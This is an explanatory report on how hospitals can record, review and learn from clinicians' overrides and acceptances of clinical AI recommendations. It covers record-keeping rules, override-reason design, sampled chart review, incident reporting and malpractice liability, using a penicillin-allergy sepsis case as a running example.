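US hospitals define a "legal medical record", the set of documents they treat as the official account of a patient's care. They have to decide whether it includes what the software displayed.

The argument for including AI output in the record is that a clinician may have acted on it. A chart that contains only the final order doesn't show why a physician gave piperacillin-tazobactam to a woman with a documented penicillin allergy. Patients also have an interest in seeing advice that affected their treatment. Under HIPAA, the federal privacy rules, a patient's right of access extends to records the hospital uses, in whole or in part, to make decisions about individuals, including records outside what the hospital labels its legal record. A displayed recommendation arguably fits that description, even if it is stored on a vendor's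 server.

The argument against filing all AI output in the patient record is that most of it is unreviewed, repetitive or replaced within minutes. A risk score that updates every 15 minutes produces 96 values a day for each patient. Filing all the output would make the clinicians' own account hard to find and mix false statements with verified ones.

The hospital can meet both concerns by keeping the clinician's account in the chart and linking it to the exact output in the audit log. Its written policy should cover any displayed output that recommended a treatment or that a clinician used to choose one, and explain how staff will retrieve that output if a patient, investigator or court asks for it. Scores that nobody saw can stay in the technical log. The hospital needs its own copy of the linked output so that the link still works after the contract with the vendor ends.

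### The US feedback function and its gaps

The federal rule HTI-1 gave certified record software a function that looks like an override record. According to the rule text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), the software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" interventions and let selected staff export it in a form that a computer can process. The export must include at least:

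- the intervention
- the action taken
- the user's feedback, if any
- the user
- the date
- the location

In the woman's case, this minimum would show which physician in the emergency department changed which recommendation, and on what date. It wouldn't identify the patient, the software version, the inputs or the displayed reasoning, although developers can add these fields.

The function probably wouldn't cover her case, because the feedback requirement applies only to evidence-based interventions, which are mostly fixed rules and reminders that follow a guideline. ONC separately defines a predictive intervention as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". This includes both trained sepsis scores and language models that recommend antibiotics. The requirement therefore leaves out the tools whose behaviour is hardest to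 reconstruct afterwards. Developers decide which definition their product meets.

National Law Review reports that HTI-5, the rule that removed the model-card requirements, keeps the feedback function but moves it to a different paragraph. The federal minimum never included feedback on predictive tools, so a hospital that wants it has to require it in the contract.

Hospitals can still build on the existing function. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) tells clinicians that they can work with their developer to decide which actions an alert should offer. A hospital could ask for "accept the diagnosis, change the drug" instead of a single "acknowledge" button. The choice of buttons affects what the exported data can show. CPSI's *DSI Dashboard and Feedback Report* (2024), a record vendor's guide, describes statistics on how many interventions the software triggered and how many users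 acknowledged or commented on. An acknowledged alert may be one that the clinician followed or one that they closed because it was in the way.

### How long European hospitals must keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Once the postponed duties take effect, hospitals will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

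The EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A clinical tool's logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to include the clinician's reason for accepting or rejecting the output. A European hospital could therefore keep every log the law requires and still be unable to explain why a clinician overrode the tool.

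Six months is also short compared with the time medical harm can take to appear. If a tool wrongly classifies a shadow on a lung scan as harmless, the patient may not learn about the cancer for two years, and by then the hospital could have deleted the log. It makes more sense to keep the record of a displayed treatment or diagnostic recommendation for as long as the hospital keeps the chart entry that the recommendation influenced.

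Privacy is a reason not to keep everything that long. Koliou and colleagues recommend keeping only what clinical accountability and security require, and telling patients what data the hospital records and how it uses them. The hospital could keep the full override record with the chart while deleting background scores and technical messages sooner. It should pause deletion for any case under investigation.

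### Guidance from medical boards and states

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, advises physicians to document their rationale when they depart from an AI recommendation and to be prepared to explain why when they follow one. The Federation represents the authorities that license US physicians, but its guidance doesn't bind physicians directly because each state board sets and enforces its own rules.

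A hospital that adopted only the documentation advice would record disagreements in detail but little about agreements. If the woman's physician had ordered piperacillin-tazobactam, the phrase "no known allergies" might not have been recorded. Even a physician prepared to explain the decision could misremember the screen six months later. An automatic log of acceptances would fill this gap without making the physician write anything.

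Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and to tell patients they use AI. Neither requirement specifies which fields a hospital should store when a physician changes a recommendation.

Koliou and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme, in which documentation increases with the tool's influence on care. For an interactive chatbot that explains approved information, they would record material responses, corrections and cases passed to a clinician. For a patient-specific prediction, they add the source of the inputs, the model version, the estimate, its uncertainty and the clinician's interpretation. For a tool that ranks or recommends treatments, they also want the basis for the ranking and its influence on the decision.

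A tool with several functions is documented at the level of its most influential function. A sepsis warning alone would therefore need the documentation for a prediction, and adding antibiotic advice would move the tool up to the last level. Koliou and colleagues developed the scheme from a literature review and their own discussions, and nobody has formally tested whether hospitals can apply it consistently or whether it prevents harm. It is still a useful response to the complaint that documenting AI means documenting everything.

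### How a hospital in Shenzhen records overrides

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at the Guangming branch of Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital. The system went live on 1 April 2025 in a 26-bed ward for soft-tissue injuries. One function uses a language model to propose a "syndrome differentiation", the pattern of illness on which traditional Chinese medicine bases treatment.

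The proposal goes through two checks before anyone uses it:

1. Software compares it with structured data such as symptoms and test results, and raises a high-risk alert if they conflict.
2. A licensed physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty reviews it alongside the original clinical data. The physician can accept it, modify it and record a reason, or reject it and write their own.

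Only the version a physician approves becomes the documented differentiation in the patient's record. The system labels unreviewed output as AI-generated and automatically logs every override for audit. Nurses can reject suggested tasks, such as a reminder to measure blood pressure, but must consult a physician before overriding a diagnostic or treatment recommendation.

This design records whether a physician changed or rejected a recommendation, which a plain "override" button would not. It also requires an active decision, so a lack of response isn't counted as approval. Peng and colleagues state that the system logs overrides, but not whether it logs acceptances in the same way or preserves the exact text and inputs that the physician saw. The requirement to give a reason applies explicitly to modifications. A physician who rejects the recommendation has to write an alternative, which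 shows what they concluded but not necessarily what was wrong with the original.

The paper reports no counts of accepted, modified or rejected proposals, so readers can't tell whether the physicians caught errors or approved nearly everything. It reports that documentation time fell from 47.3 to 18.6 minutes per patient per day, but this before-and-after comparison covers a whole package of changes, including automatic measurement of vital signs. The paper doesn't measure how long the override steps took. The hospital doesn't yet use the system for emergency or intensive care. Two mandatory checks that are reasonable for a patient with an injured back could delay the first antibiotic in sepsis.

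The hospital's rules could distort the records because they make a clinician liable for harm that results from overriding a correct recommendation. A physician who is unsure may then accept the output, or write a reason to defend themselves rather than to help improve the tool.

### Why override reasons are often poor evidence

Hospitals have collected reasons for overriding medication alerts for many years. These alerts mostly use fixed rules, so those data don't transfer directly to language models, but clinicians respond to both kinds of output while trying to finish an order.

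*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate, ranging from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about patient allergies. A hospital that recorded only that a clinician had overridden an alert couldn't have told which overrides were appropriate.

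A recorded reason is useful only if it describes the patient. Menus often offer phrases such as "clinical judgement" or "benefit outweighs risk", which fit almost any decision. If the physician in the sepsis case had chosen either, the record would have been true, but no one would have learned from it that the allergy list was blank. Free text can be just as uninformative when a busy clinician types "ok" or a full stop to get past the box.

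The wording of the menu is something a hospital can change. Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015), in *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, found that clinicians chose more appropriate reasons from a customised list than from a default one. For the antibiotic tool, a short list might contain:

- a displayed fact is wrong
- important information is missing
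- the facts are right, but the advice doesn't suit this patient
- the patient has already had this treatment
- the patient declined
- other, with a few words of explanation

The first two options point to problems staff can fix. The hospital can check the quality of the answers by comparing 50 of them with the charts and by changing the order of the list for a month. If the first reason listed is always the most popular, clinicians are clicking without reading.

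Clinicians give worse reasons when they are asked for them too often. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis score produces 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis found in the next 12 hours. If staff spent 20 seconds writing a reason for overriding each false alert, they would spend about 7 to 11 minutes writing for every case, and most of the reasons would amount to "not septic".

Requiring extra work to record a disagreement can also bias the decision. If a clinician can accept piperacillin-tazobactam with one click but must write a paragraph to change it, they are more likely to accept it, even when it is dangerous for the patient.

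### When to require a written reason

The log should run automatically for every displayed output. The hospital should ask clinicians for information only when the log can't supply it and it could matter for safety. These rules are a proposal that a hospital would have to test on its own wards.

| What happens | What the clinician adds |
|---|---|
| Accepts low-risk advice, such as a follow-up appointment | Nothing |
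| Dismisses a repeat alert when nothing has changed | Nothing; the log links it to the first response |
| Dismisses the first sepsis warning for a patient | One reason from a short list |
| Changes or rejects advice whose failure could cause serious harm | One sentence specific to the patient |
| Accepts a drug that could cause serious harm | Confirmation of the fact that matters most, such as how they checked for allergies |
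| Accepts advice that conflicts with the chart or another alert | One sentence explaining why |
| Notices a false statement in the displayed reasoning | A mark on that statement, whatever they decide about the advice |

The fifth row makes accepting a dangerous drug take about as much effort as changing it. It also records whether and how the physician checked for allergies, which is more useful than a general statement that they reviewed the advice. "Allergies checked with patient", "checked in old notes" and "unable to check" lead to different conclusions if the patient later has a reaction.

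The last row matters because a clinician can accept correct advice that comes with a false reason. If the tool had displayed "no known allergies" but recommended meropenem, the physician might have accepted both. A record of disagreements alone would have missed the error, and the next recommendation based on the blank allergy list might have been a penicillin.

In urgent cases, the physician can write the reason after treatment, within the same shift. The system should show separately when the decision was made and when the reason was written, so that nobody mistakes a later explanation for one written before the outcome was known. If many reasons are still missing at the end of the shift, the hospital should first ask for fewer, because a few specific reasons are more useful than a complete set of entries that contain only a full stop.

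## Reviewing override records to monitor the tool

The override rate is the simplest measure a hospital can compute from its records, but it counts good and bad overrides together. Suppose that on each of two wards, a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians override 150. Both wards have an override rate of 15%, regardless of how many of the wrong recommendations their clinicians overrode.

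| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 90 | 130 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 80 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 810 | 770 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 60% | 20% |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 10% | 14% |

The two wards have the same override rate, but clinicians on ward B acted on twice as many wrong recommendations.

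Reading the overrides shows how many were justified, but not how many wrong recommendations clinicians accepted. Reviewers would find that 40% of ward A's overrides stopped a wrong recommendation, compared with 13% of ward B's. But if 300 of ward A's recommendations had been wrong instead of 100, and clinicians had still rejected 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones, reviewers would find the same 40%, even though clinicians had caught only 20% of the errors. The other 240 errors would be among the accepted recommendations, which nobody had read.

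Published studies of AI tools rarely report even the override rate. The meta-analysis *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covered 50 studies. Only four reported the rate, which ranged from 12% to 38%.

### Sampling acceptances as well as overrides

A hospital can estimate the share of errors caught by reading all the overrides and a random sample of the acceptances:

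share caught = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ (wrong recommendations overridden + estimated wrong recommendations accepted)

Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 850 acceptances on each ward. On ward A they find 9 wrong recommendations, so they estimate about 38 among all 850. Clinicians there therefore caught about 60 of 98 wrong recommendations, or 61%. On ward B reviewers find 19, so they estimate about 81 among all 850, and clinicians caught about 20 of 101, or 20%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share caught is roughly 46% to 76% on ward A and 14% to 28% on ward B. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so reviewers can tell the two wards apart, which they could not do from the override rate.

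If two reviewers each spend five minutes on 350 cases, the review takes 58 hours for one ward. A smaller hospital might review 30 randomly chosen overrides and 60 randomly chosen acceptances a month, and combine three months of reviews before estimating anything. Recommendations with no recorded response need a separate sample.

A physician may later reverse an acceptance recorded in the log. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* sampled both overridden and non-overridden alerts and found that many physicians who had changed an order after an alert later re-entered the original order. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Checking later orders can also reveal accepted recommendations that were soon replaced. If a physician accepts piperacillin-tazobactam at 14:07 and replaces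 it at 14:30, someone probably noticed a problem.

Reversed orders outside the random sample are also worth reading, as are cases in which a pharmacist intervened or a nurse treated an allergic reaction. The committee should report these separately because they contain more errors than ordinary acceptances. For image-reading tools, software can also suggest cases for review. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a method that compares a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull with five other models. Reviewers could start with the scans on which the models disagree most, but they would still need the random sample because all six models can make the same mistake.

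### Judging what was known at the time

For each case, reviewers need to judge whether the recommendation was right and whether the clinician's decision was justified. The two judgments can differ, as these variations on the sepsis case show.

| What happened | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The physician rejects piperacillin-tazobactam after reading the old note | Wrong | Justified |
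| The physician rejects it out of habit, without checking for allergies | Wrong | Unjustified, but lucky |
| The physician dismisses a sepsis warning for a patient with normal blood pressure and lactate, who turns out to have early sepsis | Right | Possibly justified |
| The physician accepts piperacillin-tazobactam without checking for allergies, and the patient has no reaction | Wrong | Unjustified |

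The second row counts as a caught error in the two-ward table, but it isn't an appropriate override. A ward with many such cases has caught errors by luck and may not keep catching them.

The first question also has two parts. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) separately assessed whether each alert's content was appropriate and whether it was relevant to the patient. Piperacillin-tazobactam is a standard treatment for sepsis, so a reviewer who checked only the content might approve a recommendation that could have killed the woman.

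Knowing how a case ended makes both questions harder to answer fairly. A reviewer who knows that a patient died of sepsis tends to see the early signs as obvious. To limit this hindsight bias, an assistant can prepare a copy of the chart that stops at the moment of the decision. Reviewers judge the recommendation from that copy, then see what the clinician did and why, and judge the decision. They learn the outcome only after recording both judgments, and need it to assess harm and identify facts missing from the chart.

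Information about the clinician can also bias reviewers. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, researchers reviewed 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. Of these overrides, 200 came from a group with high override rates. The reviewers knew that some prescribers often overrode alerts, but did not know any individual's rate. A researcher summarised each chart, an attending physician reviewed it, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. Agreement was very high (kappa 0.93).

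The committee also has to decide what a clinician could reasonably have known. The woman's physician had access to the five-year-old note that listed her allergy, but nobody can read every old note before treating sepsis. One workable rule is to expect clinicians to know what was on the screen and in the allergy list, and what they could have learned by quickly asking the patient or family. If the physician had met that standard and still missed the allergy, the reviewers would fault the hospital's records, not the physician.

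### What older studies of medication alerts found

Most research on whether overrides are appropriate concerns older, fixed-rule medication alerts, so it is useful mainly as history and for its methods. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with data from 2000 to 2017. Across the studies, 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts were overridden, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

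| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |

The true spread is even wider, because the review's range for kidney alerts omits the 12% that Nanji and colleagues found in 2014, which it lists elsewhere. They also judged only 12% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered outpatients in the same years, 2009 to 2011, reported 68.2% (338 of 496). Its researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the figure isn't an average for all clinicians. With rates this varied, a vendor that calls its tool safe because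 "most overrides are appropriate elsewhere" could find a study to support almost any number.

Physicians may also override an alert while planning to follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of these overrides, physicians said they would follow the alert's advice while keeping the drug. Whether that was safe depends on whether anyone did the monitoring, so a reviewer has to look for the blood test as well as the stated reason.

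Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* describes a study of 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. According to CRICO, a malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with adverse drug events. That figure includes potential events, so it doesn't mean that six times as many patients were injured.

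The same researchers advised hospitals to suppress alerts that clinicians appropriately override. Reviewers usually judge overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, so these alerts look like good candidates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* partly supports suppressing them, since false alarms can make overriding a habit. But switching off all penicillin alerts would also remove those that could protect patients with a history of anaphylaxis. It would be safer to suppress alerts only for patients whose charts document that they have since taken the drug without a reaction.

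### Breaking the results down

The committee can learn more by comparing results across stated reasons, wards, patient groups and tool versions. If nine of 12 reports that "a displayed fact is wrong" concern patients who transferred from the same hospital, staff should check how that hospital's allergy lists arrive. Sometimes a message appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder meant for hospital admissions that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the chart. Those clinicians were right to dismiss it, and retraining them would not have fixed the problem.

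Override rates may differ between departments because their patients differ. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a record of using this type of drug before, and 4% (37 of 949, calculated from the study's counts) for patients without one. Rheumatologists probably see many patients who already take these painkillers, which could explain much of the gap, so their higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they ignore genetic risks.

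A fall in the override rate after an update is just as ambiguous. Reviewers can tell whether the advice improved only by checking a new sample of the cases in which physicians accepted it.

Dividing the data too finely produces false leads. Six reasons, ten wards, four patient groups and two versions make 480 combinations. If the committee investigates every result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it can expect about 24 investigations even if nothing is wrong. The breakdown is therefore most useful for choosing which charts to read next.

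### When treatment changes the outcome

After launch, clinicians act on the tool's predictions and their actions change patients' outcomes, so comparing predictions with outcomes can't replace the chart review.

Suppose a tool warns of sepsis in 100 patients and 40 of them have it, so its positive predictive value is 40%. Physicians treat all 100 promptly, and only 10 become severely ill. If the hospital counts a warning as correct only when the patient became severely ill, it will calculate a value of 10%. If it counts a warning as correct whenever the patient received cultures and a course of antibiotics, it will calculate 100%.

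With the first definition, better care makes the tool look worse. If a vendor retrained the model on these outcomes, it could come to associate early signs of sepsis with good outcomes. The new version might then give fewer warnings about the patients who most need them.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by relying on evidence that treatment hadn't yet altered, such as examination findings and blood cultures taken before the first antibiotic dose. If the hospital introduces the tool one ward at a time, they can also use wards where it still runs silently as a comparison, provided the patients are similar. Neither method is perfect, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists among its questions for future research how to audit a tool when outcomes arrive late or are rarely confirmed.

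### Why raw overrides make poor training data

A vendor may want to use a hospital's overrides to improve its model, labelling accepted recommendations as correct and overridden ones as wrong. On ward A, this would mislabel 130 of the 1,000 recommendations, because clinicians rejected 90 correct ones and accepted 40 wrong ones. On ward B, it would mislabel 210. Labelling every recommendation as correct would mislabel only 100.

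Retraining on override records can also hide a fault in care. Clinicians might, for example, often dismiss correct sepsis warnings for patients who need an interpreter, because taking their history is slow. A model trained on those dismissals would warn about such patients less often. The override rate would fall and the tool would appear to have improved, but more patients would go untreated.

Overrides are still useful for finding errors. On ward A, 40% of the overridden recommendations were wrong, compared with 10% of all recommendations. But most overridden recommendations were not wrong, so vendors should train only on cases that reviewers have judged, including cases where physicians accepted the recommendation. The contract should specify whether the vendor may use the records, and the hospital should withhold some reviewed cases for testing the new version.

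### How much review takes place now

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The claim is hard to check because Yesil's short post doesn't name the review. The headline also goes further than the finding, since a hospital may have oversight that its researchers didn't describe.

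Evans (2026) examined 32 publications of guidance on developing and evaluating decision-support tools and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch. Hospitals that followed such guidance closely could therefore have left clinicians out of monitoring. Cost is another likely reason. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes monitoring as rarely funded and even more rarely mandated. Hussein, Zink and colleagues reviewed 22 governance frameworks from 2019 to 2024 and found that they often assume extensive resources.

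In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They asked hospitals to keep monitoring tools after launch, with closer attention to those that influence clinical decisions, and encouraged confidential reporting of AI-related safety events. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals choose their own measures and thresholds.

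A more demanding proposal is *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a resolution that the physician Matthew Gold introduced in the American Medical Association's section for hospital medical staffs. It recommends regular physician-led meetings, for example weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, along with proposed treatments and delayed consequences. The April 2026 text is a proposal, so a hospital would need to confirm that the association adopted it before citing it as policy.

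A monthly meeting to review every suspected severe error and a random sample of the other cases would use physicians' time better than reviewing every case, which would be impractical for a widely used tool. At 5,000 recommendations a year, spending ten minutes on each would take 16 hours a week. Most of the cases would contain nothing wrong, and physicians would probably start skimming.

### Who decides and what prompts action

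The committee that approved the tool can also oversee it if some of its members use the tool. For the antibiotic advice, the committee would include a physician and a nurse from the wards that receive it, a pharmacist, a patient-safety lead, an analyst who can search the audit log and someone who understands the data feeds. A lawyer can join when needed. The vendor should answer questions but not vote. *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes a similar approach at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts when it built a hospital-wide monitoring system.

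Override records shouldn't be the committee's only evidence. IHI, a healthcare improvement organisation, recommends monitoring a tool's statistical performance, whether patients benefit, and whether clinicians use it as intended. The records mainly cover the last of these.

The committee should agree in advance on what will prompt an investigation. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* notes that researchers have not yet established which measures should trigger action, so the thresholds below are only a starting point for the invented hospital. They supplement the criteria the hospital set before launch for switching the tool off.

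| Finding | First response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed recommendation that could have killed a patient | Switch off that function the same day and search the log for similar cases |
| Three reports in a week that the same displayed fact is wrong | Check the data feed within two working days |
| A ward's override rate rises or falls by half for a month | Read 50 charts, including acceptances |
| Clinicians catch fewer than half of the wrong recommendations over a quarter | Add a pharmacist check or restrict the function |
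| Answers to the fixed test charts change without notice | Ask the vendor what changed, and suspend high-risk functions until staff have retested them |

Someone must have the authority to switch off a function at night or on a weekend without waiting for a meeting. Staff also need to know which function has stopped and what to use instead. The principle behind a suspension also appears in the American Medical Association's nonbinding October 2026 framework for agentic AI, which is software that carries out clinical tasks with some independence. Under the framework, such software should keep its clinical authority only while it performs well (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

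In the woman's case, the search would cover every patient who had a blank allergy list and received a penicillin recommendation. Suppose it finds 220 patients, 14 of whom have a serious penicillin reaction described in their old notes. If two of the 14 are still in hospital, staff can correct their lists that afternoon. Without the search, the hospital would have corrected only the woman's chart, leaving the other 14 patients at risk.

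### Reporting to the vendor and the regulator

The vendor needs the technical fields of the override record to reproduce the fault, but not the patient's name. The hospital should ask the vendor to reply in writing by a set date and to say whether other customers have reported the same problem.

In the United States, a hospital's duty to report to FDA depends on whether the tool is a medical device. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to FDA if it doesn't know the manufacturer. The woman wasn't harmed, so reporting her case would be voluntary. If the tool is exempt from device regulation, these duties don't apply even when a patient dies. The hospital can still inform the vendor and a patient safety organisation, which collects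 confidential reports from many hospitals and can look for patterns in them.

According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the EU's postponed rules will require hospitals to report serious incidents immediately to both the tool's provider and the relevant authorities. EU medical-device law already has its own reporting rules.

A hospital that wants the contractual right to share safety findings can cite the American Medical Association's policy that insurers shouldn't pay for systems whose contracts restrict disclosure of flaws, malfunctions or patient harm.

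Incident reports can't replace the sampled review. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, note that reports triggered by individual incidents are poorly suited to detecting gradual decline. If the tool's error rate rose gradually from 10% to 14% over a year, no single day would look unusual. Yang, Liu and Liu call for minimum standards on how to detect such changes, how often to report them, how to separate results by patient group, and what must happen when performance falls.

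### Telling clinicians what happened

Clinicians will stop writing useful reasons if nobody appears to read them. Reviewers should tell the woman's physician within a week or two that the override was appropriate, that old allergy notes weren't reaching the list, and that staff found 14 more affected patients. If reviewers disagree with an override, they should explain why and ask what they might have missed, since only the physician saw the patient.

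Each ward can also receive a short monthly summary with two or three anonymous cases, including at least one wrong recommendation that a clinician accepted. A summary of only the errors that clinicians caught would imply that they catch every one. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* suggests training clinicians with historical examples of tools whose performance declined, and the hospital's own cases would suit this training well.

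The hospital shouldn't use override rates to rank or discipline clinicians. A physician who knows that a high rate will count against them can lower it by accepting more recommendations, including wrong ones. If one clinician repeatedly accepts dangerous advice, a senior colleague should check whether others on the same ward make the same mistake, then go through the charts with that clinician.

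## Legal and professional responsibility after an override

A review committee looks for ways to make future decisions safer, while a court decides whether somebody must compensate an injured patient. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Licensing boards can also discipline a physician for poor care, whether or not anyone sues.

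Few courts have applied these rules to AI advice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) reported essentially no case law on the subject, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) said they studied invented cases partly because real negligence cases were still scarce. Lawyers therefore have to reason mostly from older malpractice law.

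### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

Suppose a patient with sepsis comes to harm after a tool has recommended a treatment. There are four possibilities:

| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | The patient may die of sepsis anyway, but the decision didn't cause her death, so a claim should fail | The patient missed a treatment she needed, and the physician is liable if rejecting it was unreasonable |
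| Advice was wrong | The treatment harmed the patient, and the physician is liable if a reasonable colleague would have caught the error | The physician avoided the error and answers only for the treatment chosen instead |

Price and colleagues also considered whether the advice matched the standard of care, meaning what the law expects of a competent physician. That made eight scenarios. They concluded that a physician would be liable only for departing from the standard of care and injuring the patient as a result. In four of the eight, the physician's decision harms the patient, and the rule gives these results:

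| Advice | Physician's decision | Liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care, but wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care, and right | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care, and wrong | Follows it | Yes |

Under this rule, a physician who gives standard care is legally safe whatever the software recommended. Price and colleagues therefore thought the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm what the physician already planned to do. They saw this as a problem because it discourages physicians from using AI to improve care.

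The penicillin case shows that "standard" depends on the patient. If the physician had given piperacillin-tazobactam and the woman had died, the hospital's guideline would have been no defence, because it excludes patients with her allergy. The dispute would have been about whether a reasonable physician would have discovered the allergy in the time available. A physician who could have asked her about allergies but didn't would have been in a weak position. If she had been unconscious, with no relatives present and hundreds of old notes to search, there might have been no breach, even though the drug killed her.

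HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues as predicting that relying on AI to depart from standard care would become a legal defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI" recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that they also expected AI to become part of the standard of care eventually. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 US and EU surgeons, who didn't consider AI part of the current standard, though many expected it to be.

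Some US courts have also moved from asking what physicians customarily do to asking what a reasonable physician would do. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many state courts, adopted a malpractice standard that gives less weight to custom. This change could help a physician who followed unusual advice from a well-tested tool before most colleagues used it, but it could also help a patient whose physician ignored that advice.

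### Whether a physician must defer to a more accurate machine

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that rejecting a tool's advice isn't negligent in itself, even if the tool is right more often than the average physician. The article covers English law and systems that find patterns in clinical data, such as a trained sepsis score. It doesn't cover generative AI, so its conclusions don't transfer directly to a language model that recommends antibiotics.

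Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a physician isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that disagreeing with a machine doesn't fail these tests merely because the machine is more accurate on average. A tool that is more accurate than the average physician may not be more accurate than a particular physician treating a particular patient, and the figures needed to compare them rarely exist. An average can also hide poor results for types of patients who were rare in the training data, and the physician may be unable to find out how likely the tool is to be wrong in a given case.

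Berz would hold a physician to a tool's advice only if the tool is lawful, suitable for the patient, and endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The physician must also be able to understand in clinical terms why the tool made the recommendation. Even then, rejecting the advice isn't automatically negligent, but the physician has to give a clinical reason.

The opposing view is that patients are owed the best available judgement, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Berz quotes Michael Froomkin and co-authors, who argued in 2019 that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably superior. English courts have already criticised doctors for not using available diagnostic technology when a small risk of serious harm made that choice illogical. Patients also have little reason to care whether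 their physician can explain a correct diagnosis.

An invented example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a tool and a physician each assess 1,000 patients:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 870 | 80 |
| Tool wrong | 30 | 20 |

The tool is right in 95% of cases and the physician in 90%. In 110 cases, only one of them is right, and in 80 of those (73%) it is the tool. A physician who always prefers her own answer will harm more patients than she protects. But if she has a specific reason to think the tool is wrong, such as an old allergy note that it never received, its average accuracy is a poor guide in that case.

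The objection is therefore a good argument for requiring physicians to consult a proven tool and take its advice seriously, but a weaker argument for requiring them to obey it. Berz takes a similar position on endorsed tools, arguing that "mere unease" doesn't justify declining to use one, but evidence that the tool doesn't suit the physician's patients could.

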